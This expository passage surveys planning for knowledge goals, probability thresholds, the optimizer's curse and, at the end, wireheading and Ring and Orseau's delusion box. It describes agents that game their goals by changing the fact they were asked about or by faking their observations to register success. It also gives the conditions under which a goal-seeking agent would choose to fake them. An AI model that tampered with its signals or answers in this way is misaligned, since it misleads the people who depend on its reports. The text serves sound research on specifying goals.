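The repair keeps the belief test as the rule for stopping and changes only how a designer checks in advance that the agent will reach the point of stopping. That check has to refer to world states, as a variant of the example shows. In the variant, the "tree" might be a steel lamp post, which no amount of chopping will bring down, so no plan is adequate′. But the possible moves between belief states are exactly the same as in the original example, so a definition that looks only at those moves can't distinguish the solvable problem from the unsolvable one. Sardina and colleagues suspect that probabilities would supply the missing information.

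The agent has the same difficulty while chopping. However many times the agent looks, a lamp post gives the same readings as a tree that needs one more chop. An agent that follows the plan at a lamp post never stops, though it also never wrongly concludes that it has succeeded.

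## Goals of finding something out

The goals so far have been to bring something about, such as a shut door. An agent may instead need to find out whether the door is shut, either because someone has asked or because it can't choose its next step without knowing. A goal to know whether something is so, whichever way it turns out, is a knowledge goal. With K read as "the agent knows", as in the K-fluents above, a knowledge goal about a statement *p* is:

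K*p* ∨ K¬*p*

An agent reaches the goal of finding out whether *p* is true when it knows that *p* is true or knows that *p* is false. The obvious way is to look, but the agent can also make *p* true and then know that it is.

### Painting the door

Suppose that someone asks the robot whether a door is blue. The robot has a camera and a pot of blue paint, and its belief state contains both possibilities:

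{blue, not blue} → look → {blue} or {not blue}

{blue, not blue} → paint → {blue}

Both plans leave the robot knowing whether the door is blue. Red paint would work too, because the robot would then know that the door is not blue. If the corridor is dark and the robot would have to fetch a lamp before using its camera, painting is the shorter plan, and a planner that prefers short plans will choose it. The push in the previous section would likewise leave the robot knowing whether the door is shut.

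The robot went wrong by changing the fact it was asked about, and the original colour may now be impossible to recover. This differs from false success, in which the agent believes something untrue, because the robot correctly believes that the door is blue. A better camera would not help, and no later reading will contradict the belief. The robot also has not tampered with its belief, which follows from a real change to the door.

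Checking the agent's beliefs also suits a knowledge goal better than it suited the goal of shutting the door, because a knowledge goal is about what the agent knows. But the formula doesn't specify how the agent may learn the answer, or which moment the question refers to.

### Finding out without changing

Planning researchers met this problem in the early 1990s, when they began building software agents that had to search for information. Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues (1992), in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information*, introduced UWL, a planning language that separates finding out whether something is true from making it true. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, explain how they used UWL in Rodney, a "softbot" (software robot) that carried out tasks by issuing commands to the UNIX operating system.

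In UWL, a statement can be true, false or unknown. The language also distinguishes two kinds of effect. A `cause` effect changes the world, as renaming a file does. An `observe` effect changes only what the planner knows, as counting the words in a file does. Each subgoal then carries one of three annotations:

- `satisfy` lets the planner reach the goal by any means, whether by changing the world or by observing it.
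- `find-out` tells the planner to determine whether a statement is true without changing it in the process.
- `hands-off` forbids the plan to change the statement at all.

In their example, Rodney has to find a file named `core-dump` and can use any means. (A core dump is a record that the system saves when a program crashes, and users often delete it to free up space.) Rodney might rename the file `paper.tex` to `core-dump`. A file of that name would then exist, and Rodney would know which one it was. If the user had wanted to delete the core dump, Rodney would now delete the paper.

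With `find-out`, Rodney normally has to use an action with an `observe` effect, such as listing the files in a directory. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal generalize from the example that if a description is meant to pick out a particular object, it is a mistake to change the world so that another object fits it.

Pryor and Collins write in *Planning for Contingencies* that the designers of UWL allowed the planner to answer a `find-out` question by changing the fact, but only when the plan needed that change for another purpose. If the robot also has an order to paint the door blue, it can carry out the order and then know that the door is blue. A `hands-off` goal would forbid even this change. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal suggest using one to stop Rodney from deleting any files.

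### Asking about the start

If someone asks what colour a door is and also wants it painted blue, "blue" is a poor answer when they meant the old colour. For such questions, Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, added the annotation `initially`, which refers to the moment the agent received the goal. Golden's *Leap Before You Look* describes its use in SADL, a successor to UWL, where the goal `initially(p)` requires the agent to know, by the time it finishes, whether *p* was true when it started.

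An agent can't find out *p*'s original value by changing *p*, because that only hides the value. Once it has found out the value, it is free to change *p*. A user can therefore ask an agent to find the file currently named `paper.tex` and rename it `kr.tex`. In a language that could refer only to the end of the plan, this request would require the file to have both names at once.

| Annotation | What the agent must know at the end | What the planner may not do | May the robot paint the door? |
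|---|---|---|---|
| `satisfy` | Whether *p* is true now | No restriction | Yes |
| `find-out` | Whether *p* is true | Change *p* just to get an answer | Only if the plan needs it for something else |
| `hands-off` | Nothing | Change *p* for any reason | No |
| `initially` | Whether *p* was true at the start | Change *p* before learning its value | Only after looking |

(The table assumes that either answer will do. A `satisfy` goal can also demand that *p* be true.)

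Combining `initially` with `satisfy` gives what Golden calls a "tidiness" goal, in which the agent may change *p* but must restore its original value by the end. Pressing the heavy door's button twice would always leave the door as it was, but a robot that hadn't looked still wouldn't meet the goal, because it wouldn't know the door's original position.

Golden (1999), in *Acting on information*, argues that a question about a changeable fact makes no sense unless it specifies a time. In the language he proposes there, a goal has the form Φ → Ψ. The left side, Φ, refers to the situation before the plan starts, and the right side, Ψ, to the situation after it ends. For the door, the goal could be:

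colour(door) = *c* → the report contains *c*

If the door was red at the start, the report must contain "red", whatever colour the door is by the end. Golden's rule for working backwards through a plan shows why painting can't help. To find what must hold before an action *a* for the goal to be met afterwards, the planner computes:

R*ₐ*(Φ → Ψ) = Φ → R*ₐ*(Ψ)

Here R*ₐ*(Ψ) is what must be true before *a* for Ψ to be true after it. The rule leaves Φ as it is, so no action in the plan can change the question.

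The answer can still be too long. In Golden's example, the user wants a list of people who have sent messages with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line, in order to block their email. The agent could meet this goal by listing everyone who had ever written to the user. Golden therefore adds a stricter form of goal, in which the list must contain the senders of those messages and nobody else.

### When forcing the answer is acceptable

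Whether an agent may make something true instead of checking whether it already is depends on the goal. Suppose a softbot has to compress the file `aips.tex` and plans to compress everything in the directory `/papers`. This works only if the file is in that directory. Golden allows the softbot either to check that it is there or to move it there. Moving it is fine, since the user asked for a compressed file. But if the user wants to know where `aips.tex` is, moving it to `/papers` "misses the point".

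Golden's planner, PUCCINI, can also act first and check later. The softbot could compress everything in `/papers` and then list the directory to see whether `aips.tex` was among the files. If it moved `aips.tex` there between the two commands, the list would include a file it had never compressed. In this case, changing the fact in question would make the softbot wrongly believe that it had done its job. To prevent this, Golden requires the later check to be an observation and has the planner protect the condition from change between the action and the check.

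Pryor and Collins think the limit in UWL is unnecessary, because forcing a fact is sometimes the best way to know it. In their planner, Cassandra, knowledge goals arise mainly because the agent must choose between branches of a plan. Suppose the door robot may switch on a heater only if it knows that a window is shut. If pushing the window shut is easier than looking at it, and nobody minds having it shut, the robot can reasonably push it to know that it is shut.

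This objection works for questions that a planner raises for its own use, but not for the core dump, where the user cares which file had the name before Rodney did anything. UWL can express both cases, because a designer can mark the window as a `satisfy` goal and the file name as a `find-out` goal. The designer has to choose the annotation, because the planner can't tell which one is right.

### Hard cases

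Some tests change the fact they are meant to reveal. For example, the only way to test whether a match is good is to strike it, but a good match is spent once it lights. Read literally, `find-out` rules out this test because striking the match changes the fact in question. Golden's explanation of `initially` also seems to rule it out, since he says that an action that changes a fact can't reveal its original value. Yet the flame does reveal that the match was good. His 1999 language can describe such a test because it lets an action's effects depend on what was true beforehand. In this case, a flame appears after the strike if the match was good before it. The agent can then answer the question about the start, but a person who wanted a good match to use later will be no better off.

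A test can also change the world without changing the fact being tested. Golden considers the goal of finding out whether the combination of a safe is 31-24-15. The agent can dial that number and see whether the safe opens. Dialling may open the safe, but it doesn't change the combination. Golden uses the example to argue against planners that require an agent to know in advance that an action will have the desired effect. Under that requirement, the agent would have to know the combination before it could dial the number to find out. The annotations should exclude changing the combination to 31-24-15, which would also let the agent know the combination.

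The annotations restrict only the agent's own plan, so they don't prevent a fact from changing by itself. Suppose a door was open when someone asked about it, but a draught shuts it before the robot arrives. The robot sees a shut door and has changed nothing itself. If it concludes that the door was shut when the person asked, its answer is false, even though the camera worked correctly.

That conclusion is sound only if nothing else changes the door. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) assume that the world changes more slowly than their planner, XII, plans and acts. Their softbot relaxes this assumption by giving beliefs expiry times and trying to recover from errors. An expiry time can prompt the agent to look at the door again, but a second look can't show what colour or position the door had before the first.

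The agent's own later actions can make an answer out of date too. In an example from Golden and colleagues, XII lists the lengths of all the files in a directory and then compresses one of them. It no longer knows that file's length, so it treats the compression as a threat to the goal of knowing every file's length. If the user had asked what the lengths were at the start, the first list would still be a good answer.

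Etzioni, Lesh and Segal give Rodney's description of `wc`, the UNIX command that counts the words in a file. Before running it, Rodney must find out the file's name and `satisfy` the condition that the file is readable. Rodney may therefore change a private file's access settings in order to count its words, a side effect that no annotation mentions. The count would be correct and the words unchanged, but other people might be able to read the file. A user who foresaw this could add a `hands-off` goal for the access settings, or a tidiness goal that required Rodney to restore them, though the tidiness goal would still leave the file exposed for a while.

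Golden notes a similar danger with the safe, which may have an alarm that goes off if the agent tries one combination after another. Golden and colleagues use the story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man can find out what is behind a door only by opening it, to show that a planner sometimes can't guarantee success even though a successful plan exists. The `find-out` annotation permits the man to open the door, even though he may be killed, because opening it doesn't change whether a lady or a tiger was behind it.

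### Questions about knowledge in later planners

Later languages for planning with knowledge often define sensing so that it cannot change the world. In *Knowledge And The Action Description Language A*, a sensing action has no effect on the world. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey of planners built on logic programming, describes rules that keep every fact about the world unchanged when the agent senses something. Under these rules, the agent also cannot sense a fact it already knows.

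Zhao and colleagues accept that any robot action can both change the world and provide information, but they simplify by dividing actions into those that only change the world and those that only provide information. This often works. To see whether a cup is empty, a robot may have to take off the lid, put it on the table and look in from above. Removing the lid is an action and looking is an observation, and neither changes what is in the cup. Striking the match can't be divided this way, because it both uses up the match and provides the answer.

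Even if every observation is harmless, an agent asked to find out a door's color can still paint the door, because painting isn't an observation. In the planning model of Zhao and colleagues, a goal must be true in the robot's final belief. If the goal were only to know whether a cup is empty, and the robot could pour out the contents, pouring would meet the goal because the robot would then know the cup was empty. This isn't a defect for their own task of clearing out a drawer, since the user wants the drawer to end up empty.

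A designer can repair the goal even in a planner that has no `initially` annotation. The model needs a second fact that records the door's original colour and that no action can change. Suppose the door was either blue or red. Each possible state is then a pair, with the original colour first and the present colour second:

{(blue, blue), (red, red)} → look → {(blue, blue)} or {(red, red)}

{(blue, blue), (red, red)} → paint it blue → {(blue, blue), (red, blue)}

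If the goal is to know the door's original colour, the robot can achieve it by looking at the door, and may paint it afterwards. If the robot paints first, both original colours are still possible and looking can no longer distinguish them, so the robot is in a belief dead-end unless it has another source of information.

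## Probability thresholds, and when a high belief can be trusted

Suppose a planner's goal is a closed door. If it keeps only a set of possible states, it can never stop while one of those states is an open door with a jammed switch. If it instead gives each state a probability, it can stop once the door is likely enough to be closed. It will then sometimes stop with the door still open, and how often depends on how accurate its probabilities are.

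### Beliefs with numbers

In this kind of planning, a belief state *b* is a probability distribution over world states, and *b*(*s*) is the probability that the agent gives to state *s*. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies T(*s* | *s*′, *a*), the probability that action *a* leads from state *s*′ to state *s*, and O(*o* | *a*, *s*), the probability of the reading *o* if *a* has led to *s*. After doing *a* and receiving *o*, the agent applies Bayes' rule:

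*b*ₐᵒ(*s*) = O(*o* | *a*, *s*) × Σ T(*s* | *s*′, *a*) *b*(*s*′) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum over all earlier states *s*′ gives the probability of *s* after the action but before the reading. The agent then multiplies this by how likely the reading would be in *s*, and divides by the total over all states so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the door robot thinks a door is equally likely to be open or shut. Its sensor reads "shut" with probability 0.9 if the door is shut and 0.2 if it is open. After one "shut" reading, the robot's belief that the door is shut is

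0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.818

and after a second it is 0.953, if the two readings err independently.

A threshold goal is met when the believed probability of a formula reaches a set level θ. With θ = 0.95, the robot keeps looking after the first reading and stops after the second.

### Robot goals written as thresholds

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2013), in *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, used such goals to control a two-armed PR2 robot that moved boxes and cans around a table. One of their example goals is

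BIn(cup, cupboard, 0.05)

which means that the robot believes, with probability greater than 0.95, that the cup is in the cupboard. To test it, the program works out a region that should contain the whole cup with that probability, and checks that the region lies inside the cupboard. The calculation of the region is approximate, so even the stated 95% isn't exact.

The main loop runs until the current belief state is in the set that the goal describes. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez point out that, for the part of the program that chooses actions, the "environment" includes the state estimator, which updates the beliefs.

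They work through a small example with one object and three possible locations. The goal is to believe with probability 0.95 that the object is in location 0. A look misses an object that is there 20% of the time and reports one that isn't there 10% of the time. An attempt to move the object fails 20% of the time and leaves it where it was. Applying Bayes' rule to their published run gives these beliefs:

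| Action | Reading | Location 0 | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Look in 0 | Not seen | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Look in 2 | Not seen | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Look in 0 | Not seen | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Look in 1 | Seen | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Move from 1 to 0 | None | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Look in 0 | Seen | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The robot can't stop after the move, because an action that fails a fifth of the time can't by itself produce a belief of 0.95. The planner therefore has to add a final look, whereas a plan for a procedural goal would have ended with the move.

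A threshold can also express a knowledge goal. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez write BVLoc(0.05) for the condition that some location, no matter which, has a probability of at least 0.95. In *Act, Perceive, and Plan in Belief Space for Robot Localization*, Colledanchise, Malafronte and Natale (2020) used this kind of goal for a robot that had to find out where it was. The robot moved around and looked for landmarks until the probability of its most likely location reached the chosen threshold.

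### Rewards on states and rewards on beliefs

Most work on POMDPs uses rewards instead of goals. The designer gives each state and action a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and the agent averages it over its belief:

ρ(*b*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*s*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

If the reward is 1 when the door is shut and 0 when it is open, the averaged reward is the probability that the door is shut. It is linear in the belief, so raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.94 to 0.95. With a goal threshold of 0.95, the first change has no effect on whether the goal counts as reached, while the second is enough to end the robot's work.

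Averaging can also hide short periods of danger. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) note that a limit on an average total allows individual moments to deviate from it, and they constrain the robot's beliefs along the way instead.

Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, let the designer reward the belief directly. One of their rewards is negative entropy, which for a door that is either open or shut is

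1 + *b*(shut) log₂ *b*(shut) + *b*(open) log₂ *b*(open)

This measure is 0 when the robot is completely uncertain and 1 when it is certain either way, so it suits a knowledge goal. It would be no use for the goal of getting a door shut, because certainty that the door is open also scores 1.

Colledanchise and colleagues argue that rewards on states can't express a goal of being sure, but Araya-López and colleagues explain that a designer can often get round this by adding a final action in which the agent states its best guess, and rewarding a correct guess. For the door, the robot could have an action "declare the door shut" that gives a reward of 1 if the door is shut and −19 if it is open. The average reward for declaring is then 20*b*(shut) − 19, which is positive only when the robot's belief that the door is shut is above 0.95.

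That rule has the same threshold, but the robot behaves differently once its belief passes that threshold. The table shows what one more look would do when the robot's belief is 0.953.

| Way of scoring the belief | Score now | Average score after one more look |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged reward for a shut door | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 1 if the belief is at least 0.95, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.867 |
| Negative entropy | 0.726 | 0.811 |
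| Best choice between declaring and staying silent | 0.059 | 0.679 |

The last row counts the cost of a wrong declaration, so a robot scored that way should look again unless looking costs more than 0.62. The second row gives it a reason not to look, since an "open" reading would drop its belief to 0.717. (A robot with an ordinary threshold goal has simply stopped by then.)

Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward is a convex function of the belief, the value of acting optimally from that belief is also convex. This lets them adapt standard solving methods. With a convex reward, extra information never lowers the average score. Their theorem doesn't cover the threshold score, which isn't convex.

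*Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (Conkey and Hermans, 2020) also allows for uncertainty about the goal itself, as when a robot has to intercept a moving target. It describes the goal as a probability distribution, and the planner chooses actions that bring the predicted distribution over the robot's final state close to it.

### What reaching the threshold guarantees

Suppose the door robot visits 1,000 doors, of which 500 are shut, and takes two readings at each. It gets two "shut" readings at 405 of the shut doors (500 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 20 of the open ones (500 × 0.2 × 0.2). It therefore declares success at 425 doors and is right about 405 of them, or 95.3%, which matches its stated belief.

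This works for any threshold goal if the model is correct, meaning that the starting probabilities, the effects of actions and the sensor's error rates are all right and the agent applies Bayes' rule exactly:

- Take all the runs in which the agent stops because its belief has reached θ, and group them by history, the exact sequence of actions and readings up to that point.
- The agent's belief after a history *h* is the probability that the goal holds given *h*. In the long run, this is the fraction of runs in that group in which the goal holds.
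- The agent stopped, so this fraction is at least θ in every group. It is therefore at least θ over all the groups together.

In symbols, with *G* for the goal:

Pr(*G* | stop) = Σ Pr(*h* | stop) *b*ₕ(*G*) ≥ θ

The guarantee holds however often the agent looks, and even if it chooses each action based on earlier readings, because the history includes all of this. A poor sensor doesn't weaken the guarantee either, though it may make the agent stop later or never.

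The 95% guarantee holds across all runs taken together, but not necessarily for each kind of door. Every declaration of success at an open door is wrong. If the wind keeps blowing all of a user's doors open, the guarantee doesn't apply to that user unless the robot's starting probabilities account for the wind.

The belief also has to take the whole history into account. A belief is calibrated if its stated probability matches how often it is true. A program can be calibrated on single pictures and still be unsafe as a stopping rule. Suppose a camera program gives a high score to 38% of pictures of shut doors and 2% of pictures of open ones. If half of all doors are shut, 95% of high-scoring pictures show a shut door, so the program can correctly give each of them a 0.95 probability of showing one.

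Suppose a robot takes pictures of a door until one gets a high score. If the errors are independent, it will eventually get such a picture at every door, open or shut, so it will always declare success and be right half the time. Bayes' rule prevents this because the low-scoring pictures count as evidence that the door is open. After two low scores and a high one, the correct belief is 0.88, and the robot should carry on.

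### What sensing alone can do

Before its first reading, the robot can calculate how its belief might change. The sensor will read "shut" with probability 0.55, raising the belief to 0.818, or "open" with probability 0.45, lowering it to 0.111. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.55 × 0.818 + 0.45 × 0.111 = 0.5, which equals the belief before the reading.

This holds for any sensor as long as looking doesn't change the door:

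Σ Pr(*o*) *b*ᵒ(*G*) = Σ Pr(*o* and *G*) = Pr(*G*) = *b*(*G*)

An agent with a correct model therefore can't expect looking at the door to raise its belief that the goal holds, but it can expect pushing it to do so, because pushing makes the door more likely to be shut.

The same fact limits how often an agent can reach a threshold by sensing alone. Let *p* be its starting belief, and let it stop the first time its belief reaches θ. After any number of readings, counting the runs that have stopped at the belief they stopped with, the average belief is still *p*. The stopped runs contribute at least θ each to that average, and the others contribute at least 0. So

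*p* ≥ θ × Pr(stopped), which gives Pr(stopped) ≤ *p*/θ

In the three-location example, the robot begins with a belief of 0.3 that the object is already in location 0. Its first plan is to look there twice and see the object both times, which Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez call "(over) optimistic". The plan works with probability 0.2. The robot's chance of reaching a belief of 0.95 without moving anything would be at most 0.3/0.95, or 32%, however often it looked.

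If the starting belief is high, the bound allows more declarations of success than there are successes. With *p* = 0.9 and θ = 0.95, the robot can declare success in up to 94.7% of runs although the door is shut in only 90%. A sensor that always reads "shut" at a shut door, and reads "shut" 47.4% of the time at an open one, produces exactly this result after one reading:

| In every 1,000 runs | Door shut | Door open |
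|---|---|---|
| Robot declares success | 900 | 47 |
| Robot does not | 0 | 53 |

The robot is right in 95% of its declarations, as the guarantee requires, but it misses nearly half of the open doors. With a perfect sensor, it would declare success in only 900 runs. A designer who cares mainly about open doors should therefore check how often the robot misses them, as well as the threshold.

However, the bound keeps errors from accumulating. At most a fraction 1 − θ of declarations can be wrong, so wrong declarations make up at most *p*(1 − θ)/θ of all runs. For a robot that starts with a belief of 0.5, that is 2.6% of all runs, or 5.3% of the open doors, however long it keeps looking. The earlier robot, which dropped its goal at the first false reading, had no such limit on its errors.

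### When the model is wrong

The robot assumed that the sensor's errors were independent when it raised its belief from 0.818 to 0.953 after the second "shut" reading. If the second reading only copies the first, as with a jammed switch, the robot will get two "shut" readings at 450 shut doors and 100 open ones. It will still report 95.3%, but it will be right at only 450 of those 550 doors, or 81.8%. Its errors will be nearly four times as common as it calculates. Even if only one second reading in fifty is a copy, the true probability falls just below 0.95.

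More readings widen the gap. After ten "shut" readings in a row, the robot calculates odds of more than three million to one that the door is shut. If all ten are copies of the first, the correct odds are still 4.5 to one.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez acknowledge in a footnote that noise in real robots is seldom independent, but they consider assuming independence accurate enough for planning. Planning can work with a rough model because the robot observes its new belief after each action and can plan again. Errors in the estimator are not corrected this way, and Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez found it critical to make the estimator as accurate as possible. Their estimator also discards a detection if the object's position seems highly unlikely given current beliefs. This protects against stray readings, but a robot that is confident and wrong could discard the reading that would have corrected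 its belief.

The earlier repair of recording in each world state whether the sensor works also helps here. Suppose one sensor in ten gets stuck on its first reading. The correct belief after two "shut" readings is then 0.936, so the robot looks again, and a third "shut" reading raises its belief to 0.965. If it kept looking and kept getting "shut", its belief would peak at 0.969 after four readings and then fall to 0.909 after twenty. A working sensor would probably have made at least one error by then, so a long run of identical readings suggests a stuck sensor, which provides only one reading's worth of evidence.

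*Belief-State Engine* (2026), which describes how to add Bayesian belief tracking to language-model planners, recommends the general version of this repair. If the designer is unsure of the probabilities in the agent's model, the agent can treat them as hidden facts and hold beliefs about them too. The paper concludes that "none of the guarantees survive" if the model is simply wrong, and adds that classical belief-space planners fail in the same way.

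A slightly wrong model loses the formal guarantee but may still be good enough. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how far a sensor's true probabilities can differ from the modelled ones before a policy's average reward falls below a level the designer chose. The worst-case reward never rises as the allowed difference δ grows, so their program can find the largest acceptable δ by repeatedly narrowing an interval. They report that the method can handle problems with tens of thousands of states.

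A similar calculation works for the two-reading rule at the door. Suppose the designer wants at least 90% of declarations to be right. In the worst case, the sensor reads "shut" with probability 0.9 − δ at shut doors and 0.2 + δ at open ones. The rule meets the standard if the first probability is at least three times the second, so δ can be at most 0.075.

Kraske and colleagues distinguish errors that stay the same from errors that may depend on what has happened so far. A copied reading is an error of the second kind. After a false "shut" reading, the chance of another rises from 0.2 to 1. That difference of 0.8 is more than ten times what the rule can tolerate.

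The starting probabilities also matter. If the robot assumes that half of all doors are shut when only a tenth are, then out of every 1,000 doors it will get two "shut" readings at 81 shut doors and 36 open ones. For each of these doors it will again report a 95.3% probability that the door is shut, but it will be right only 69% of the time.

*Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (Donley and Moore, 2026) studies a less obvious failure, in which the estimator makes the best use of its information but the planner has information that the estimator lacks. The paper's case is a tilt-rotor aircraft landing on a ship. Near the deck, the aircraft has to pitch, which takes the deck out of its camera's view for several seconds. The estimator doesn't receive the planner's commands, so while the deck is out of view its estimate drifts in a direction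 that the planner could have predicted.

The estimator's errors don't average zero on flights where the planner has just ordered this manoeuvre, even if they do over all flights. In simulation, a conventional planner, which assumes that errors average zero, underestimated the error more than two seconds ahead by a factor of 5.7. Donley and Moore's planner, which predicts the drift, came within a factor of 1.3. They ran only 16 paired landings, but the cause is general, since a belief can be calibrated on average and still be wrong in the situations that the agent's own choices produce.

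### Why search favours overestimated plans

A planner can introduce an error by comparing many plans and picking the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. This happens because picking the highest estimate favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, as well as options that are good.

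In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a decision-maker who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment is smaller when one option really is better. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts it at 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper. It grows with the number of options, reaching about 2 for 30 equally good ones, a figure Muehlhauser (2011) discusses in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

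With a threshold goal, this error can make an agent conclude that it has succeeded when it hasn't. Suppose the door robot has ten ways of pushing a door, with different hands, speeds and angles, and each shuts the door 90% of the time. The designer's estimates of these rates are right on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will then be about 96%. A planner looking for the shortest way to a belief of 0.95 will choose that push, because the robot then appears not to need to look at the door afterwards. The robot pushes once, believes with probability 0.96 that the door is shut, and stops, although the push shuts the door only 90% of the time.

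If the designer had picked one push in advance, the estimate for that push would have averaged about 90%, and the robot would usually have had to look. The search turned harmless scattered errors into a consistent overestimate, which met the threshold and let the robot stop without looking.

A reading after the push removes much of this error. If the robot believes that a push works 90% of the time and then gets a "shut" reading, its belief is 0.976. If the push really works only 80% of the time, the correct figure is 0.947. The ten-point error has shrunk to three. But a planner may also choose between sensors and viewpoints, and it will then favour those whose accuracy the designer has overestimated. (If the plan includes an action that disables the sensor, no later reading can correct the belief at all.)

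Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayes' rule before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the true probabilities for the ten pushes vary around 90% with a standard deviation of four points, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. Half of any estimate's distance from 90% is then likely to be error, so the designer should reduce 96% to 93%, and the robot would have to look. The adjusted figures are correct conditional probabilities, and choosing the highest doesn't disappoint on average. But to make the adjustment, the designer has to know how large the errors usually are.

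*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that faces this difficulty when inserting gears into a gearbox. The robot learned each insertion in simulation, along with a function that predicts how well the insertion will go from any given gear position. The planner allows an insertion only if the robot believes, with a probability above a threshold, that the gear is in a position where the prediction is good enough. Otherwise the robot first takes a closer look.

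Curtis and colleagues warn that the learned function is probably not calibrated for positions that training didn't cover. A planner that relied on it everywhere could select insertions just where the function's predictions were too high. They therefore count only positions that were common enough in training, which adds a second threshold. Both thresholds have to be tuned by hand for each task, and Curtis and colleagues expect that removing the second would require a measure of the learned function's uncertainty.

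*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) takes a more cautious approach for agents that can observe the state but don't know exactly what their actions do. The planner considers every model within a set distance of its estimated model and scores each plan by its value under the worst of them. If the true model is within that distance, a plan's score is never higher than its true value, so the planner can't overestimate the plan it chooses.

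A simple precaution for the door is to require a reading after the last push before the robot may stop, whichever push the planner prefers. Capping the modelled success rate of every push at 0.9 would rule out stopping after a single push at an open door, but two pushes that fail independently would still bring the belief to 0.99 without any reading. Under the planning rules in the three-location example, a move can bring the belief to at most 0.8, so a plan to reach 0.95 has to end with a look. Such looks didn't prevent every failure on the real PR2. Some runs ended when a box slipped in the robot's fingers and then hit the table or the cupboard, because the robot's model of where it was holding the box had become very inaccurate.

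## Wireheading: goals defined on observations, beliefs or states

So far, the door robot has only become confident that a door is shut by pushing it and reading sensors. An agent that makes its own plans might find a shorter way to get the signal of success, such as taping down the switch. This is wireheading, and whether it satisfies the goal depends largely on whether the designer defined the goal on the agent's observations, its beliefs, or the state of the world.

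The term "wireheading" goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Rats could push a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of the brain, and they neglected eating to push it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the rats to reinforcement learning agents, which learn to choose actions that bring a high numerical reward. Such an agent may find an action that raises the reward signal directly. An agent that has a goal but no reward signal cannot do this, so wireheading needs a broader definition to cover it.

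### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses optimally but that no computer could run. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would take control of its reward channel, according to GreaterWrong's wiki page *Delusion Box*. The agent alternates between acting and receiving an observation. A utility function gives each history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected total, weighting future steps by how far off they are.

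The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and a program *d* for the box. If the world sends the observation *o*ᵉ, the agent receives *d*(*o*ᵉ). The box at first passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to deliver any observation at all. Ring and Orseau considered four types of agent:

| Agent | What its utility depends on | Does it use the box? |
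|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its latest observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Whether its observations so far meet the goal | Yes, to produce observations that meet it |
| Prediction-seeking | Whether it predicted its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it has ruled out | Not consistently, because the box hides the world it is learning about |

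Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to having such a box. A reward-seeking agent that uses the box can expect an average reward of at least *P*. Suppose that without using the box, it would get an average reward of *r* if the box exists and the full reward of 1 if it doesn't. Then it can expect at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*) by leaving the box alone, so using the box is better once *P* > 1/(2 − *r*). When *r* = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

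The goal-seeking agent matters more here, because it has a goal and no reward. Its utility is *g*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ), which is 1 at the moment when the goal is reached and 0 otherwise. Only observations appear in this function. The agent's actions and the state of the world don't. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Let *n* be the length of the shortest series of observations that would meet the goal, and *l* the number of steps the agent would need without the box. Then:

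- Value of using the box: more than *P* × 2⁻ⁿ
- Value of not using it: less than 2⁻ˡ

The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when *P* > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ.

Suppose a robot's goal is to observe the reading "pressed" once, so *n* = 1. If it would take five steps to drive to the door and a sixth to push it, *l* = 6, and the robot will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 32 chance that the box exists. Requiring the reading to last for sixty steps would add 59 to both *n* and *l*, so the threshold would stay at 1 in 32. If the honest route were as short as the faked one, the robot would have no reason, under the inequality, to use the box.

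Ring and Orseau present these as arguments and don't claim to have proved all of them. They assume that the agent has explored enough to make *P* as high as the argument needs, and that it loses nothing by blinding itself. They drop the second assumption in the second half of the paper, where the world can damage the agent's program. A goal-seeking agent might then look for somewhere safe before it uses the box, or pursue its goal without the box if that is less dangerous.

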